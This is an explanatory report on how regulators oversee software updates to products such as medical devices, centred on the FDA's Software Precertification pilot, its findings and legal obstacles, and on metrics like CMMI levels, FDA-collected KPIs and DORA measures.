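# Regulating software updates: reviewing the developer's process or reviewing each product

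## Why software updates strain product-by-product approval

Software update regulation is the part of product safety law that covers changes to software after a product has gone on sale. It matters most for products that need official permission before sale, such as medical devices, cars and aircraft. Lawmakers wrote most of those permission rules with physical goods in mind, which are finished when they leave the factory. But a developer can replace the software in a heart monitor or a car years after the customer bought it, and some developers release a new version every week or two.

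Regulators have two broad ways of dealing with this. In product-level review, a regulator checks that one product, or one version of it, is safe before allowing it on the market. In process review, a regulator examines how an organisation develops, tests, releases and monitors its software, whatever the product, to judge whether the next version will be safe before it has been written.

Product review and process review can reach different conclusions, because a careful company will occasionally ship a dangerous version and a careless one may submit a version that happens to be safe. The two reviews also use different evidence. A product reviewer reads test results and clinical data for one version, and the conclusion applies only to that version. A process reviewer reads change records, defect counts and the history of past releases, and makes a forecast that holds for as long as the company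 keeps working the same way.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried out process review in a pilot for medical software. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes two assumptions the pilot was meant to explore. The first was that a company that consistently applies sound development and monitoring processes will produce safe and effective software. The second was that some of what makers file with each product describes company-wide practices, and that overseeing those practices continuously could work better than reviewing them again in every filing. The case for process review depends mostly on the first assumption, because if good processes don't lead to safe products, reading less repeated paperwork would save the regulator time without telling it anything about safety.

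### What approval before sale assumes

A regulator has the most leverage before a product goes on sale, when the maker wants permission and no customer has been harmed. Every unit will also be alike, so one examination can cover many thousands of units, but only as long as they don't change.

FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually file a premarket notification, called a 510(k), to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. Makers of high-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. The Congressional Research Service, in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), describes this system as evaluating a device at a single point in time and expecting it to stay largely unchanged in use. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, likewise write that FDA's frameworks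 date from an era of static devices.

Cars are regulated in a similar way under type approval, in which an authority confirms that a vehicle design meets the rules and the maker may then sell vehicles of that design. An over-the-air update can change how cars already on the road brake or steer, so that they match a design no authority has examined. Two UN regulations, 155 on cybersecurity and 156 on software updates, address this by having authorities assess the maker's management systems. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency calls this audit-based approach very different from that of conventional vehicle rules. Its assessors examine the systems a manufacturer submits and conduct interviews.

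Machine learning further weakens the assumption that a device stays the same after approval. In a 2019 discussion paper, FDA distinguished "locked" algorithms, which give the same output each time for the same input, from adaptive ones, which keep learning after sale and may produce different outputs from the version the agency first cleared. A device that uses generative AI can also change without a release from its maker, when another company updates the underlying model. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarises an August 2026 FDA discussion paper in which the agency considers accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The proposal implies that review before sale is no longer enough on its own for such devices.

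### Six releases in the queue

A hypothetical developer shows the arithmetic. Suppose that it ships every two weeks, which makes 26 releases a year, and that a regulator had to review every release for 90 days. The average number of releases waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one waits:

26 × 90 / 365 ≈ 6.4

The regulator would have about six releases of the same product under review at any time, and users would be running software roughly three months old. Each version would build on the ones before it. If a reviewer found a defect in the oldest, the other five would probably contain it too, and the developer would have to correct and resubmit them all.

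The developer could instead submit one batch of updates each quarter. This would shorten the queue, but a fix finished the day after a submission would wait about 90 days for the next batch and another 90 for the review. The reviewer would also get more changes at once, which would make a single bad one harder to spot.

FDA's target for a 510(k) is 90 days, which is a realistic estimate but perhaps an optimistic one. *Study Shows Extended FDA Clearance Time for Medical Devices*, in In Compliance Magazine, cited averages of 140 to 175 days in a year of staff cuts at the agency. At that pace, the same developer would have ten to twelve releases waiting. Part of the gap may come from how the days are counted. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 measures many of its targets in "FDA days", the days on which a submission is under review at the agency, while a maker waiting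 to sell counts every day. Of the fifteen review goals for 2024 that FDA could already judge, it met fourteen and missed the one for total time to decision on 510(k)s. High-risk devices have a separate route for significant changes, including software changes, which FDA calls the 180-day supplement. At 180 days per release, about thirteen releases would be waiting.

Most software changes to a device already on the US market do not need a new submission today, so they do not wait in a queue for FDA review. FDA says only that "many" do not need one and gives no share, but "most" seems a fair reading because small fixes and maintenance make up so much of ordinary software work. Federal rules require a new 510(k) only when a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in its intended use. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets either condition,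 with help from FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017).

The guidance takes the manufacturer through a series of questions. A new submission is unlikely to be necessary if the change strengthens cybersecurity and affects nothing else, or if it only returns the device to the specification FDA last cleared. The manufacturer probably has to file if the change creates a risk of serious injury that the cleared device does not already control, requires a new safeguard against such an injury, or could significantly affect how the device performs its clinical task. Otherwise, the manufacturer documents its reasoning, keeps the record and releases the update. If routine testing then turns up anything unexpected, it goes through the questions again.

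For changes below the filing threshold, FDA relies on the manufacturer's quality management system, the documented procedures and records the company uses to control design, testing, changes and complaints. The manufacturer must by law review, approve and document each design change, and an FDA investigator may ask to see the records. American device law therefore already relies on the developer's process for many updates, but FDA does not first assess whether a particular developer deserves more trust than others. The manufacturer also decides whether to file, even though it has an interest in avoiding the wait.

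### The cost of waiting and the cost of not looking

Review delays good changes along with bad ones. A device with a known fault can keep harming patients while the correction awaits review, and an attacker who has learned of a security hole can exploit it before the patch is approved. FDA argues that swift software and cybersecurity updates can reduce a device's risk. Congress took a similar view in 2022, when it required makers of internet-connected devices to maintain security processes and to plan how to address newly found vulnerabilities in a reasonable time.

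Under the 510(k) rules, more important safety improvements are more likely to be delayed. A manufacturer that changes a device intending to significantly improve its safety, for instance to reduce a known risk or respond to reports of injuries, will likely have to file a new 510(k) and may not distribute the changed device until FDA clears it. The exception is a change that only restores the device to what FDA cleared before. A cosmetic bug fix, by contrast, can be released immediately. The reason for requiring review is that a change big enough to noticeably improve safety could also reduce it.

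Unreviewed changes carry their own risks, often ones the developer did not foresee. FDA gives the example of an operating system upgrade that disrupts the device drivers or the code embedded in the device. It also warns that code maintenance, which is meant to leave the software's function unchanged, sometimes alters it. The risk grows when the software is not clearly divided into modules, because a change in one place can then affect places that nobody thought to test. An inspector who examined how the company structures its code might well anticipate this problem, which an outside reviewer of a single release might miss.

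Software also fails differently from hardware. A worn part breaks in one unit at a time, and an engineer can estimate how often. A programming error is in every copy of the software and causes every copy to fail under the same conditions, so an update that reaches all users overnight can expose all of them to the same error. Because software errors are systematic in this way, FDA holds that the usual statistical methods cannot give the probability of a software failure. It tells manufacturers who cannot estimate the overall probability of harm to judge the risk by its severity alone.

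Small changes also add up. Suppose the developer of a program that detects irregular heartbeats moves the alarm threshold by one per cent in each of ten releases. No single change looks significant, but the tenth version behaves noticeably differently from the one FDA cleared. The agency therefore tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the last one it cleared, and to file again once the accumulated difference is significant.

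Whether delaying an update or skipping its review does more damage depends on the change. Delay does more damage when people are already exposed to a known fault, the fix is narrow, and the developer can quickly undo it if it goes wrong. Security patches are the clearest example, followed closely by repairs that return a device to its cleared behaviour. Skipping review does more damage when the update changes what the device decides, such as the dose a pump delivers or when a car brakes, and the resulting harm would be severe and slow to detect. A scan-reading program that begins to miss tumours gives no error message, so restoring the previous version helps only once somebody has noticed the problem.

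Some updates, such as an urgent correction to a dosing formula, are dangerous both to delay and to release without review. A general preference for speed or caution can't settle what to do in such a case. The developer's record is useful evidence, but reviewers can't tell from it whether this particular formula is right.

Several arrangements lie between reviewing every version and reviewing only the company. Under a predetermined change control plan, a regulator authorises a list of future changes together with the device, and the maker may ship them without a new submission. Under delegated approval, a regulator lets an approved company certify some of its own work. In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in.

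### Management-based regulation

Other industries faced this problem before software developers did. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff". By the 1990s, faster production lines had put new demands on inspectors' time, and the public was most worried about microbial contamination, which inspectors could hardly see or smell. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to work out for themselves where contamination could enter, where they could stop it, what limit to set at each of those points, and what to do when they exceeded it. The plants had to keep records, which the department's inspectors could read, and the inspectors could still take samples of the meat.

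*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses this as one of its cases and gives the approach its name. Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan and control its own risks in pursuit of a public goal, but lets the firm choose how. The paper distinguishes it from two more familiar kinds of rule by the stage at which the government intervenes in a firm's work. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. Technology-based rules apply later and govern how the firm acts, for example by prescribing equipment, while performance-based rules set a result the firm must reach.

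Governments differ in how strict they make the duty. After the 1984 chemical accident in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people, American regulators moved towards a rule that they adopted in 1992. It requires firms that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, certify those procedures every year and provide for an audit every three years. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up a plan for using less, but not to carry it out.

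Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for this kind of rule is strongest under two conditions. The first is that firms differ from one another or change their technology often, so no single prescribed method suits them all. The second is that the government cannot easily measure the result it cares about, so it has little basis for a performance standard. Software developers fit this description fairly well. They use different tools and replace them often, and the harm from a bad update may be too rare or too slow to appear for a regulator to measure it release by release.

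Precertification approves a developer in advance, which earns its products a lighter review or none. This goes further than the meat rules, under which inspectors stayed on site and could test the product even when a plant had an excellent plan. With less inspection of the product, a mistaken judgement about the developer does more harm.

Coglianese and Lazer describe the benefits of regulating a firm's process as potential. This approach relies on the firm's knowledge of its own operations, which is better than any official's, but the firm has no natural incentive to share that knowledge or to spend money on a danger to other people. Unless the regulator can make firms take the public goal seriously, both in planning and in carrying out the plan, they will probably not implement costly plans in ways that serve that goal.

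## The FDA's trial of certifying developers instead of products

The FDA ran its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot from July 2017 to September 2022. The agency was trying to identify in advance which developers take safety seriously, so that it could review their products less closely. Healthcare Dive reported that it chose nine companies to take part, including Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson. No product reached the market with a lighter review because of the pilot, since the FDA kept every submission on the ordinary route while it compared the two approaches. It eventually concluded that existing law did not let it run the programme it had designed.

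The pilot covered "software as a medical device", meaning software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. This includes a phone app that diagnoses a skin condition but not the code that drives an infusion pump. The FDA hoped to extend the programme to all medical device software once it had some experience.

### The Working Model

The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (January 2019), known as the Working Model, sets out a design with four parts: an appraisal of the developer, a decision about how much review each product needs, a shortened review for the products that need one, and monitoring after sale.

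In the Excellence Appraisal, the FDA would assess a developer's culture, processes and performance data against five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and proactive culture. Clinical responsibility means running clinical evaluations properly and considering labelling and how people use the product. A company with a proactive culture looks for problems and learns from its users without waiting for complaints. These principles are too broad to check directly, so the FDA broke them into smaller elements across twelve areas of a company's work, such as leadership, change control, testing and managing outsourced work.

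For each element, the company would explain what it does and which key performance indicators (KPIs) it uses. A KPI is a number an organisation tracks to judge its own work, such as defects per release or rollbacks per release. A rollback returns users to the previous version after a faulty release. In one of the FDA's examples, the company checks its control over code changes by counting the bugs that come back because somebody mixed up versions or components. If the count falls from one release to the next, the process is probably working, but if it stays flat or rises, updates may be introducing errors.

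Appraisers would also pick some of the company's products, follow how its staff built them and talk to the engineers and clinicians involved. FDA expected this to take two to five days. The main aim was to judge how capable the company was, not to collect evidence that it had broken a rule, so FDA stressed that an appraisal was not an audit. FDA wanted to eventually accredit outside organisations to carry out the appraisals.

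The company would propose its own KPIs and decide which business unit FDA should appraise. This flexibility makes sense because a small start-up and a multinational do not track the same KPIs, and two divisions of one large company may work quite differently. But a company could also choose its best-run team and the KPIs on which it already does well. FDA planned to review how relevant and robust the KPIs were, which would help only if the appraisers knew enough about the business to notice what was missing.

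The second part of the design dealt with the product. The FDA borrowed a risk scale from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The scale combines how serious the patient's condition is with how much the medical decision relies on the software's output.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
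|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Type IV carries the most risk. A program that diagnoses a life-threatening condition is type IV, while one that only gathers background information about the same condition is type II, presumably because a clinician still has to weigh that information against other evidence.

The amount of review a product received would depend on its risk type and the developer's level of precertification. Level 1 was for companies that satisfied all five principles but had little or no record of delivering products. They could sell certain lower-risk software without review. Level 2 was for companies with a proven record, and they could also skip review for certain moderate-risk software. All other products would go through a streamlined review.

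A streamlined review would leave out the documents about how the company generally develops software, which the appraisers would already have covered. The reviewer would still examine how the clinical algorithm works, the clinical data, the hazards and security threats specific to the product, its labelling and its test results. The FDA expected this review to be faster, but it also expected the length to depend on the amount and complexity of the clinical data. A streamlined review might therefore have saved little time for a product with a large clinical study.

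Once a product is on sale, the company would analyse health outcomes, users' experience and technical performance, and share the results with FDA at intervals, for example every quarter. FDA's Working Model gives the example of a program that looks for signs of disease in scans and also records the radiologist's final reading. The company sees that radiologists are overruling the program more often, traces this to a software defect and issues a correction. FDA then sees the error rate recover, which counts in favour of the company keeping its status. The company can detect the problem this way because a radiologist checks every result. If users act on the software's output without checking it, the company has nothing to compare that output with.

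Precertification would not last indefinitely. A merger, a major reorganisation, a move into a new clinical field or recurring problems with patients could lead to another appraisal. So could repeated failures in streamlined review, which would give the FDA reason to doubt its original judgement.

The rules for updates were among the least finished parts of the pilot's design, although they matter more than the rules for the first version to a developer that ships every two weeks. FDA told commenters that it was still working out how precertified companies could modify their products, and that it would keep using its 2017 guidance on software changes in the meantime. The pilot therefore mainly examined how new products enter the market, even though the main reason for it was that software changes quickly.

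### What the tests compared

The FDA described its tests in a companion document, *Software Precertification Program: 2019 Test Plan*. The agency wanted to find out whether an appraisal and a streamlined review together give reviewers as good a basis for judging a product as a full submission does.

For the retrospective test, staff randomly picked submissions from different product areas that FDA had already reviewed, according to Mulero (2019), in *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot*. They extracted the parts that a streamlined review would include and gave them, with a mock appraisal summary, to reviewers, who considered whether they could reach a decision. FDA staff had compiled the summary from public comments and visits to the nine participants. It described a composite company, so the reviewers were not reading findings about the maker of the device they were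 judging.

In the more realistic prospective test, companies about to file a new submission volunteered for a real appraisal and then filed the usual full submission. FDA staff used the appraisal and parts of the submission to assemble a mock streamlined package, and a separate team of reviewers tried to decide from that package alone. If the team found a gap, it could ask for the missing part of the full submission. The FDA based its official decision on the full submission. Mulero reported that the first product in the pilot was Somryst, Pear Therapeutics' software for treating chronic insomnia and depression in adults.

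Letting reviewers request missing information was a sensible way to find out what an appraisal fails to cover. If several reviewers of different products asked for the same document, FDA would know that it belonged in the streamlined package.

But both tests compared the information that reviewers had, and neither measured harm to patients. If reviewers reached the same decision with the short package as with the full one, that would show that the missing documents didn't affect the decision, but the decision could still be wrong. Matching decisions also would not show that companies with good appraisals go on to ship safer updates, which a regulator needs to know before it stops reviewing each update.

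FDA could hardly have answered that question with nine companies. Suppose that each shipped 26 releases a year and that one release in 200 harmed patients:

9 × 26 / 200 ≈ 1.2

The whole group would have about one harmful release a year, far too few to tell whether the companies with better appraisals had fewer of them. Minor defects are more common and would give more data, but a company's record on minor defects may not be a good guide to its risk of a serious one. Including some careless developers would also have helped. FDA wanted a broad range of companies in the tests, large and small, with and without experience of medical devices, but a badly run company is unlikely to volunteer for several days of scrutiny.

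The standard for success was also weak. The FDA would consider the model confirmed once it no longer needed changes from one submission to the next, but that might happen simply because the test cases were all alike, even if the model did not work well.

In 2020, the FDA decided to look for more test cases among submissions it had already authorised. This gave it more material, but authorised devices cannot show whether a lighter review would let through a device that a full review would have stopped, which is the more worrying kind of mistake for a safety regulator.

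### From a favourable update to a cautious report

In its 2019 mid-year update, the FDA reported encouraging early results. Reviewers in the retrospective test could generally reach a decision from the mock appraisal summary and the streamlined package, and the FDA concluded that the two together could be sufficient for a review. The first real appraisals took three or four days, with a team that included at least a software expert, a clinician and specialists in premarket review, compliance and business operations. The FDA said companies could demonstrate the elements in the Working Model and that these gave a comprehensive view of what a company could do.

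Jeff Shuren, then head of FDA's device centre, was more careful when he spoke to other regulators that September. In the slides for his talk, *U.S. FDA Update* (Shuren, 2019), he repeated the favourable results but added that FDA needed more appraisals before it could reach firm conclusions.

A year later, FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reported that reviewers working from the streamlined packages varied in what extra information they needed to match the outcome of an ordinary review. They also needed the documents that link a product's intended use to its clinical evaluation and performance. The companies had plenty of measures of user experience and technical performance, but FDA had more trouble finding measures of whether patients' health improved. This gap is significant because monitoring after sale was supposed to make up for the lighter review before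 it, and FDA has to judge a device's effectiveness as well as its safety.

The final report of 2022 is less encouraging about the same retrospective test. FDA found that an appraisal helped product reviewers in only two forms. One was a short statement that the company had passed, which the reviewer would accept without asking for more. The other was a detailed report, which the reviewer would study with the particular device in mind. Summaries between the two left reviewers with more questions than answers, particularly those who had not seen an appraisal first-hand.

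The two accounts are compatible. The 2019 update says that reviewers could *generally* make a decision, which is consistent with many of them having questions along the way. It also describes the reviewers as experienced with software, so they may have found it easier than most to fill in what a summary left out. But the 2022 finding matters more for a working programme. A reviewer who reads a two-page summary of an appraiser's three-day visit may learn that the company tests its software thoroughly, but not whether it tested the one function that could hurt somebody. The appraiser may well know, but if outside organisations had taken over the appraisals, as the FDA intended, almost every FDA reviewer would have had only the summary.

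The two useful forms of appraisal, a short statement and a detailed report, both have drawbacks. A short statement requires the product reviewer to trust the appraisal completely. A detailed report takes time to write and read, and Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, points out that it may burden a company as much as the documents it replaces. The programme was supposed to save people from reading about the same processes with every product, and a report that reviewers must study afresh for each device saves little of that reading.

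Some of the trouble came from how FDA ran the appraisals. It set no criteria or KPIs in advance because it did not want to constrain the design too early, and the resulting findings were too unspecific to support regulatory decisions. Starting without fixed criteria was reasonable for an exploratory project, and the visits helped FDA collect some 250 KPIs and metrics that might serve as criteria later. But the pilot never properly tested the kind of appraisal a regulator would use, with known criteria and a result that a second team could reproduce. FDA concluded that routine appraisals would need elements defined in advance and specially trained teams.

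FDA's most important finding was that appraisals would not be sufficient to replace device-specific clinical and cybersecurity reviews "for all moderate-risk devices". The phrase could mean that appraisals are never enough for such devices or only that they are not always enough. Lenz takes it as a sign that moderate-risk devices still need review before sale even when the company has passed an appraisal. FDA was not ready to let even low-risk devices through on an appraisal alone, saying that it needed further development before it could identify which ones would be suitable.

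A review of the developer's process cannot replace clinical evidence for each product. A developer can write clear requirements, test every line of code against them and fix bugs within a day, and still have chosen a warning sign that does not predict the disease. The software would then do what its makers intended but be of no use to patients. Good development practice makes such a mistake more likely to come to light, but a reviewer can only rule it out by looking at how the product performs in patients. Security is similar because each product has its own connections and weak points, even when the company's habits are excellent in general.

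This finding mainly weakens the case for the Working Model's plan to let Level 2 companies sell certain moderate-risk software without review. It has little effect on streamlined review, which always included the clinical data and the product's particular security threats. The FDA still thought that appraisals could reduce the number of individual reviews, and that the remaining reviews could focus on clinical performance, security and whatever else an appraiser cannot see.

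FDA also found that appraisers learned more from performance data showing whether a process worked, and kept working, than from written procedures. Remote appraisals, which FDA had adopted partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic, were less thorough than visits but still valuable. Some companies could show that they followed their procedures, others that they also tracked KPIs to support safety, and the most mature could give specific examples of changing a product because of a KPI. Such examples are probably the best evidence, since a company can easily track KPIs without using them.

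### Three legal obstacles

FDA designed the pilot to fit within the powers it already had, and this limited what it could learn.

FDA's pilot had nine participants, which left the agency with few devices to study. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it collects the same information from ten or more people or companies, and FDA stayed below that threshold. In 2019 it invited other companies to volunteer as test cases, but a year later *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, noted that FDA had not made clear how many had joined or what kind of companies they were.

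The FDA also could not demand more data from the pilot's participants than the law already required. The participants volunteered a good deal, but in different forms, and the FDA struggled to turn it into a method it could apply consistently across companies. When sharing is voluntary, a company can also stop providing its data once the results turn bad.

The third obstacle concerns how new types of device are classified. The law automatically puts a new type of device in the highest risk class because there is no earlier device to compare it to. If the risk is actually low or moderate, the maker can ask FDA to place the device in a lower class by filing a De Novo request. When FDA grants a request for a moderate-risk device, it also sets "special controls", which are requirements specific to that type of device. Makers of similar devices can then use the ordinary 510(k) route if they meet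 the same controls.

In *Software Precertification Program: Regulatory Framework* (2019), the FDA explained how it would use the De Novo route to give its appraisals of developers some legal force. The appraisal would supply some of the information required in a De Novo request. The special controls could then include elements of the appraisal or require the company to collect data after sale. The company could release a later modification without a new 510(k) if the controls adequately addressed its risks and the intended use stayed the same.

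Special controls apply to every device of a given type, whichever company makes it. If FDA had granted a pilot participant's De Novo request for a new kind of sleep-therapy app and based the special controls on that company's appraisal, every later maker of an equivalent app would have had to meet them. Makers outside the pilot could have filed an ordinary 510(k) without undergoing an appraisal, but they would still have had to show that they met requirements written for the pilot. FDA had too few devices to test the idea properly, and it could not limit the effects of the test to the companies that had agreed to take part.

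The FDA report therefore calls for new legislation. It does not specify what the law should contain, but the obstacles suggest some provisions. Congress could let FDA study more companies, require them to supply comparable data and limit lighter review to companies that have passed an appraisal. These powers would make a better trial possible, but would not by themselves show that appraisals predict safe updates. A law that created the full programme immediately would rely on that assumption, which the pilot did not test.

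### Objections and FDA's replies

Critics had raised the question of legal authority years before FDA answered it. In October 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith sent FDA a 12-page letter with at least 50 questions, including where its authority for the programme came from and how it would pay for the work without the fees that companies normally pay for reviews (MobiHealthNews, 2018).

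The FDA accepted in the Working Model that the full programme might need a new statute, and it published the Regulatory Framework to show how the pilot could go ahead without one. It also sent the senators a detailed reply in June 2019. They still doubted whether the new approach could adequately protect the public and whether current law allowed even the pilot, according to the Office of Senator Tina Smith in *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA's Oversight*.

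The 2022 report settles only part of this dispute. FDA conceded that it could not practically implement the Working Model under existing law, but not that it had lacked the authority to run a pilot. In *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022), Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies and had warned FDA about the legal problem early on, said the agency had wasted time and resources on a programme it should have known was not feasible. He also blamed the industry for enthusiastically supporting it. Given the outcome, he seems right about the full programme. But FDA said from the start that the pilot was partly meant to find out whether it should seek new powers, and some of the problems, such as the half-useful summaries, would have been hard to foresee without a pilot.

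In response to safety concerns, FDA said that products from precertified companies would have to meet the same legal standard as all others, and that the programme changed only when and how the agency gathered the evidence. But a standard protects patients only if somebody checks that products meet it, and under the full programme FDA would not have checked some products before they were sold. The reply was more convincing for the pilot, because each product in the tests still went through ordinary review.

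Medtech Insight reported in 2019, in *One Small Step For US FDA, But Maybe A Giant Leap*, that at least one critic thought FDA had not addressed whether certain companies would gain an unfair advantage. Participants benefited from the pilot even without faster approval, because they spent years discussing with FDA what makes a good developer and could shape the criteria their competitors might later face. FDA tried to counter this by opening the tests to other volunteers and inviting public comments on each version of the Working Model.

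Al-Faruque observes that companies entering the field would probably be at a disadvantage against established ones with plenty of data to support an appraisal. FDA had created Level 1 partly for this reason, so that a company with no medical product on the market could still qualify. But Level 1 companies would have had to submit some products for review that Level 2 companies could sell without review. FDA probably could not have removed this disadvantage completely, because a company's record is some of the best evidence an appraiser has, and without it the regulator would have to judge companies mainly on their plans.

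When FDA published the first version of the Working Model, Thompson told Health Data Management, in *FDA unveils working model for software precertification program*, that the agency was offering faster approvals in exchange for more authority, and that companies should understand this before joining. By 2022 he suspected that FDA wanted to publish data about companies to embarrass them into improving. The Working Model gives this suspicion only limited support. FDA intended to post basic information about each product on its website, including the product's performance, but it planned to keep companies' KPI reports confidential as far as freedom of information law allowed. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company deserves its status.

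### The idea since 2022

The FDA has not withdrawn the idea. In July 2026, its *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* page listed the pilot as completed and repeated that a new approach could benefit fast-changing devices but would require a change in the law. In the 2022 report, the FDA suggested that a new route could supplement the existing ones.

Thompson thought FDA could act without waiting for Congress. He preferred another idea the agency proposed in 2019, which was to let a maker describe in advance how its algorithm may change and how it will test each change. He argued that FDA could do much of this under its existing powers and had already authorised some products on that basis. The predetermined change control plan grew out of this approach. It requires much less work from FDA than precertification does, because the agency approves particular changes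 to a particular device and doesn't have to assess the whole company.

The Pre-Cert Working Model proposed accepting less certainty before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards, for a moderate-risk product for a small group of patients, where a large clinical study is difficult. FDA could accept a less certain study result, and the company would collect further data for two years after the product went on sale. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI later raised the same trade-off.

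## How an organisation's ability to ship safe updates is measured

A regulator can judge a developer on its written procedures, evidence that staff follow them, and data on how its releases turned out. For example, a company's written procedures might require every release to have a tested way of returning users to the previous version. Test logs from the last twenty releases would show whether engineers followed that rule. The outcome data would be how often a release went wrong and how long users waited to get the previous version back.

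These kinds of evidence can conflict. Staff may ignore a sensible rule, or follow it and still ship faults because it addresses the wrong risk. A company with poor procedures can also have a good record for a while, perhaps because it is lucky or because one careful engineer catches every fault. If the record depends on that engineer, it would be a poor guide to how safe the company's updates will be after the engineer leaves.

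### Grading a company's maturity

At the end of the Pre-Cert pilot, FDA described three levels of maturity, from companies that followed their documented processes to those that had improved a process or a device because of a key performance indicator. Evidence that a company has reached the third level shows that it learns from its data, but not that it rarely fails. A developer that ships many faults has more chances to improve, and may be able to show an appraiser more examples of improvement than one whose releases mostly work.

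Third-level evidence shows that a company learns from its data, but not that it rarely fails. A developer that ships many faults has more to learn from, so it may be able to give an appraiser more examples of learning than a developer whose releases mostly work.

The software industry has graded organisations in a similar way for decades. The best-known scheme is Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute for the US Department of Defense. It has five levels:

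1. Initial: success depends mostly on the efforts of individuals.
2. Managed: each project plans and tracks its work.
3. Defined: the whole organisation has standard processes, which projects adapt to their needs.
4. Quantitatively managed: the organisation uses statistics to control those processes.
5. Optimizing: it keeps improving them on the basis of what it measures.

CMMI's upper levels resemble FDA's third level, since both require a company to act on its measurements. Neither scheme sets a failure rate that the company must achieve. A CMMI rating is therefore evidence about how an organisation works, and a regulator that relies on it must also assume that organisations working this way ship fewer dangerous faults.

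### What companies count

During the pilot, FDA sorted the KPIs that companies commonly used into nine categories. For each category, the table gives one example from the appendix to FDA's 2022 report and one way a reader could misinterpret it.

| Category | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Complaints in a period ÷ units sold in that period | Can rise when sales fall, because owners of older units still complain |
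| Data quality | Data errors ÷ items in the data set | Gives a wrong postcode the same weight as a wrong dose |
| Defects | Confirmed defects ÷ thousands of lines of code | Can fall because developers write longer code |
| Activations and adherence | Products activated ÷ products sold | People may use a program that does not help them |
| Regression testing | Failed repeat tests ÷ all repeat tests, for parts the update should not affect | Depends on how much the tests cover |
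| Releases | Failed deployments in the past 30 days | Ignores how many deployments there were |
| Rollbacks | Time the product is unavailable during a rollback | Omits faulty releases that nobody rolled back |
| Services | Working time ÷ total time | A program can be available and give wrong answers |
| Security | Average length of a security incident | Omits intrusions that nobody noticed |

None of the nine categories directly covers whether patients get better. Activations and adherence come closest, but they only show whether people use the product.

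The companies also lacked a common vocabulary, so many of the KPIs that FDA collected overlapped. For example, the appendix calls the table's measure of failed deployments a "deployment failure rate", although the formula only counts failures. A company with four failures in 100 deployments would look worse on this measure than one with two failures in two deployments.

FDA's list of formulas also leaves out acceptable ranges and target values, though FDA saw companies using them. A regulator would need such thresholds to decide whether a developer's numbers were good enough. It might set one limit for every company, which would be easy to enforce but would suit some products badly. Or it might ask each company to justify its own limit, but then companies would again be choosing the standard they are judged by.

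### The DORA measures

Many software teams already use a smaller and more standard set of measures from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google Cloud. Its four original measures of software delivery have officially become five. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines them in words that translate into these formulas:

- Deployment frequency = deployments ÷ length of the period
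- Lead time for changes = time of deployment − time when the developer committed the change to version control, the system that stores the code
- Failed deployment recovery time = time of recovery − time of failure
- Change failure rate = deployments that needed immediate intervention ÷ all deployments
- Rework rate = unplanned deployments made because of an incident ÷ all deployments

DORA groups the first three as measures of throughput, meaning how many changes a team can deliver over time, and the last two as measures of instability. The interventions counted in the change failure rate are typically rollbacks or "hotfixes", which are small urgent corrections.

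If a developer makes 26 planned releases in a year, and two of them fail and need one hotfix each, it has deployed 28 times. Its change failure rate is 2/28, or 7.1%, and its rework rate is the same. Counting the hotfixes as deployments slightly lowers the failure rate, which would otherwise be 2/26, or 7.7%.

A fast recovery may also mean less for a medical device than for a website. Restoring a website fixes it for every user at once, but an app on patients' phones is fixed only when each phone has installed the new version. The measures in FDA's appendix account for this better, because some of the companies studied counted how many installed copies a release had affected and how many they had updated.

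Frequent releases were common among respondents to DORA's 2025 survey. The largest group, 31.5%, deployed between once a week and once a month, and 16.2% deployed on demand, several times a day. Only 3.6% deployed less than once every six months.

DORA argues that teams need not sacrifice stability for speed. It sorted respondents into seven groups, and the two that did well on both speed and stability made up 40% of the sample. Another 15% were in a group that delivered slowly but reliably. A regulator therefore can't infer much about safety from release frequency alone.

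DORA also advises teams to compare an application with its own past, and cautions that the measures show what is happening but not why. A regulator choosing which companies deserve a lighter review would have to compare companies with each other. The DORA measures may be more useful to the regulator as a warning that a particular company's performance is getting worse.

### Do better processes lead to fewer failures?

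*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examines 30 software products that one large information technology firm developed over 12 years. It compares each product's quality with the maturity of the process used to develop it, measured using the forerunner of CMMI. Products from more mature processes had fewer defects for their size. Reaching a higher maturity level took extra effort, but the savings from better quality outweighed it.

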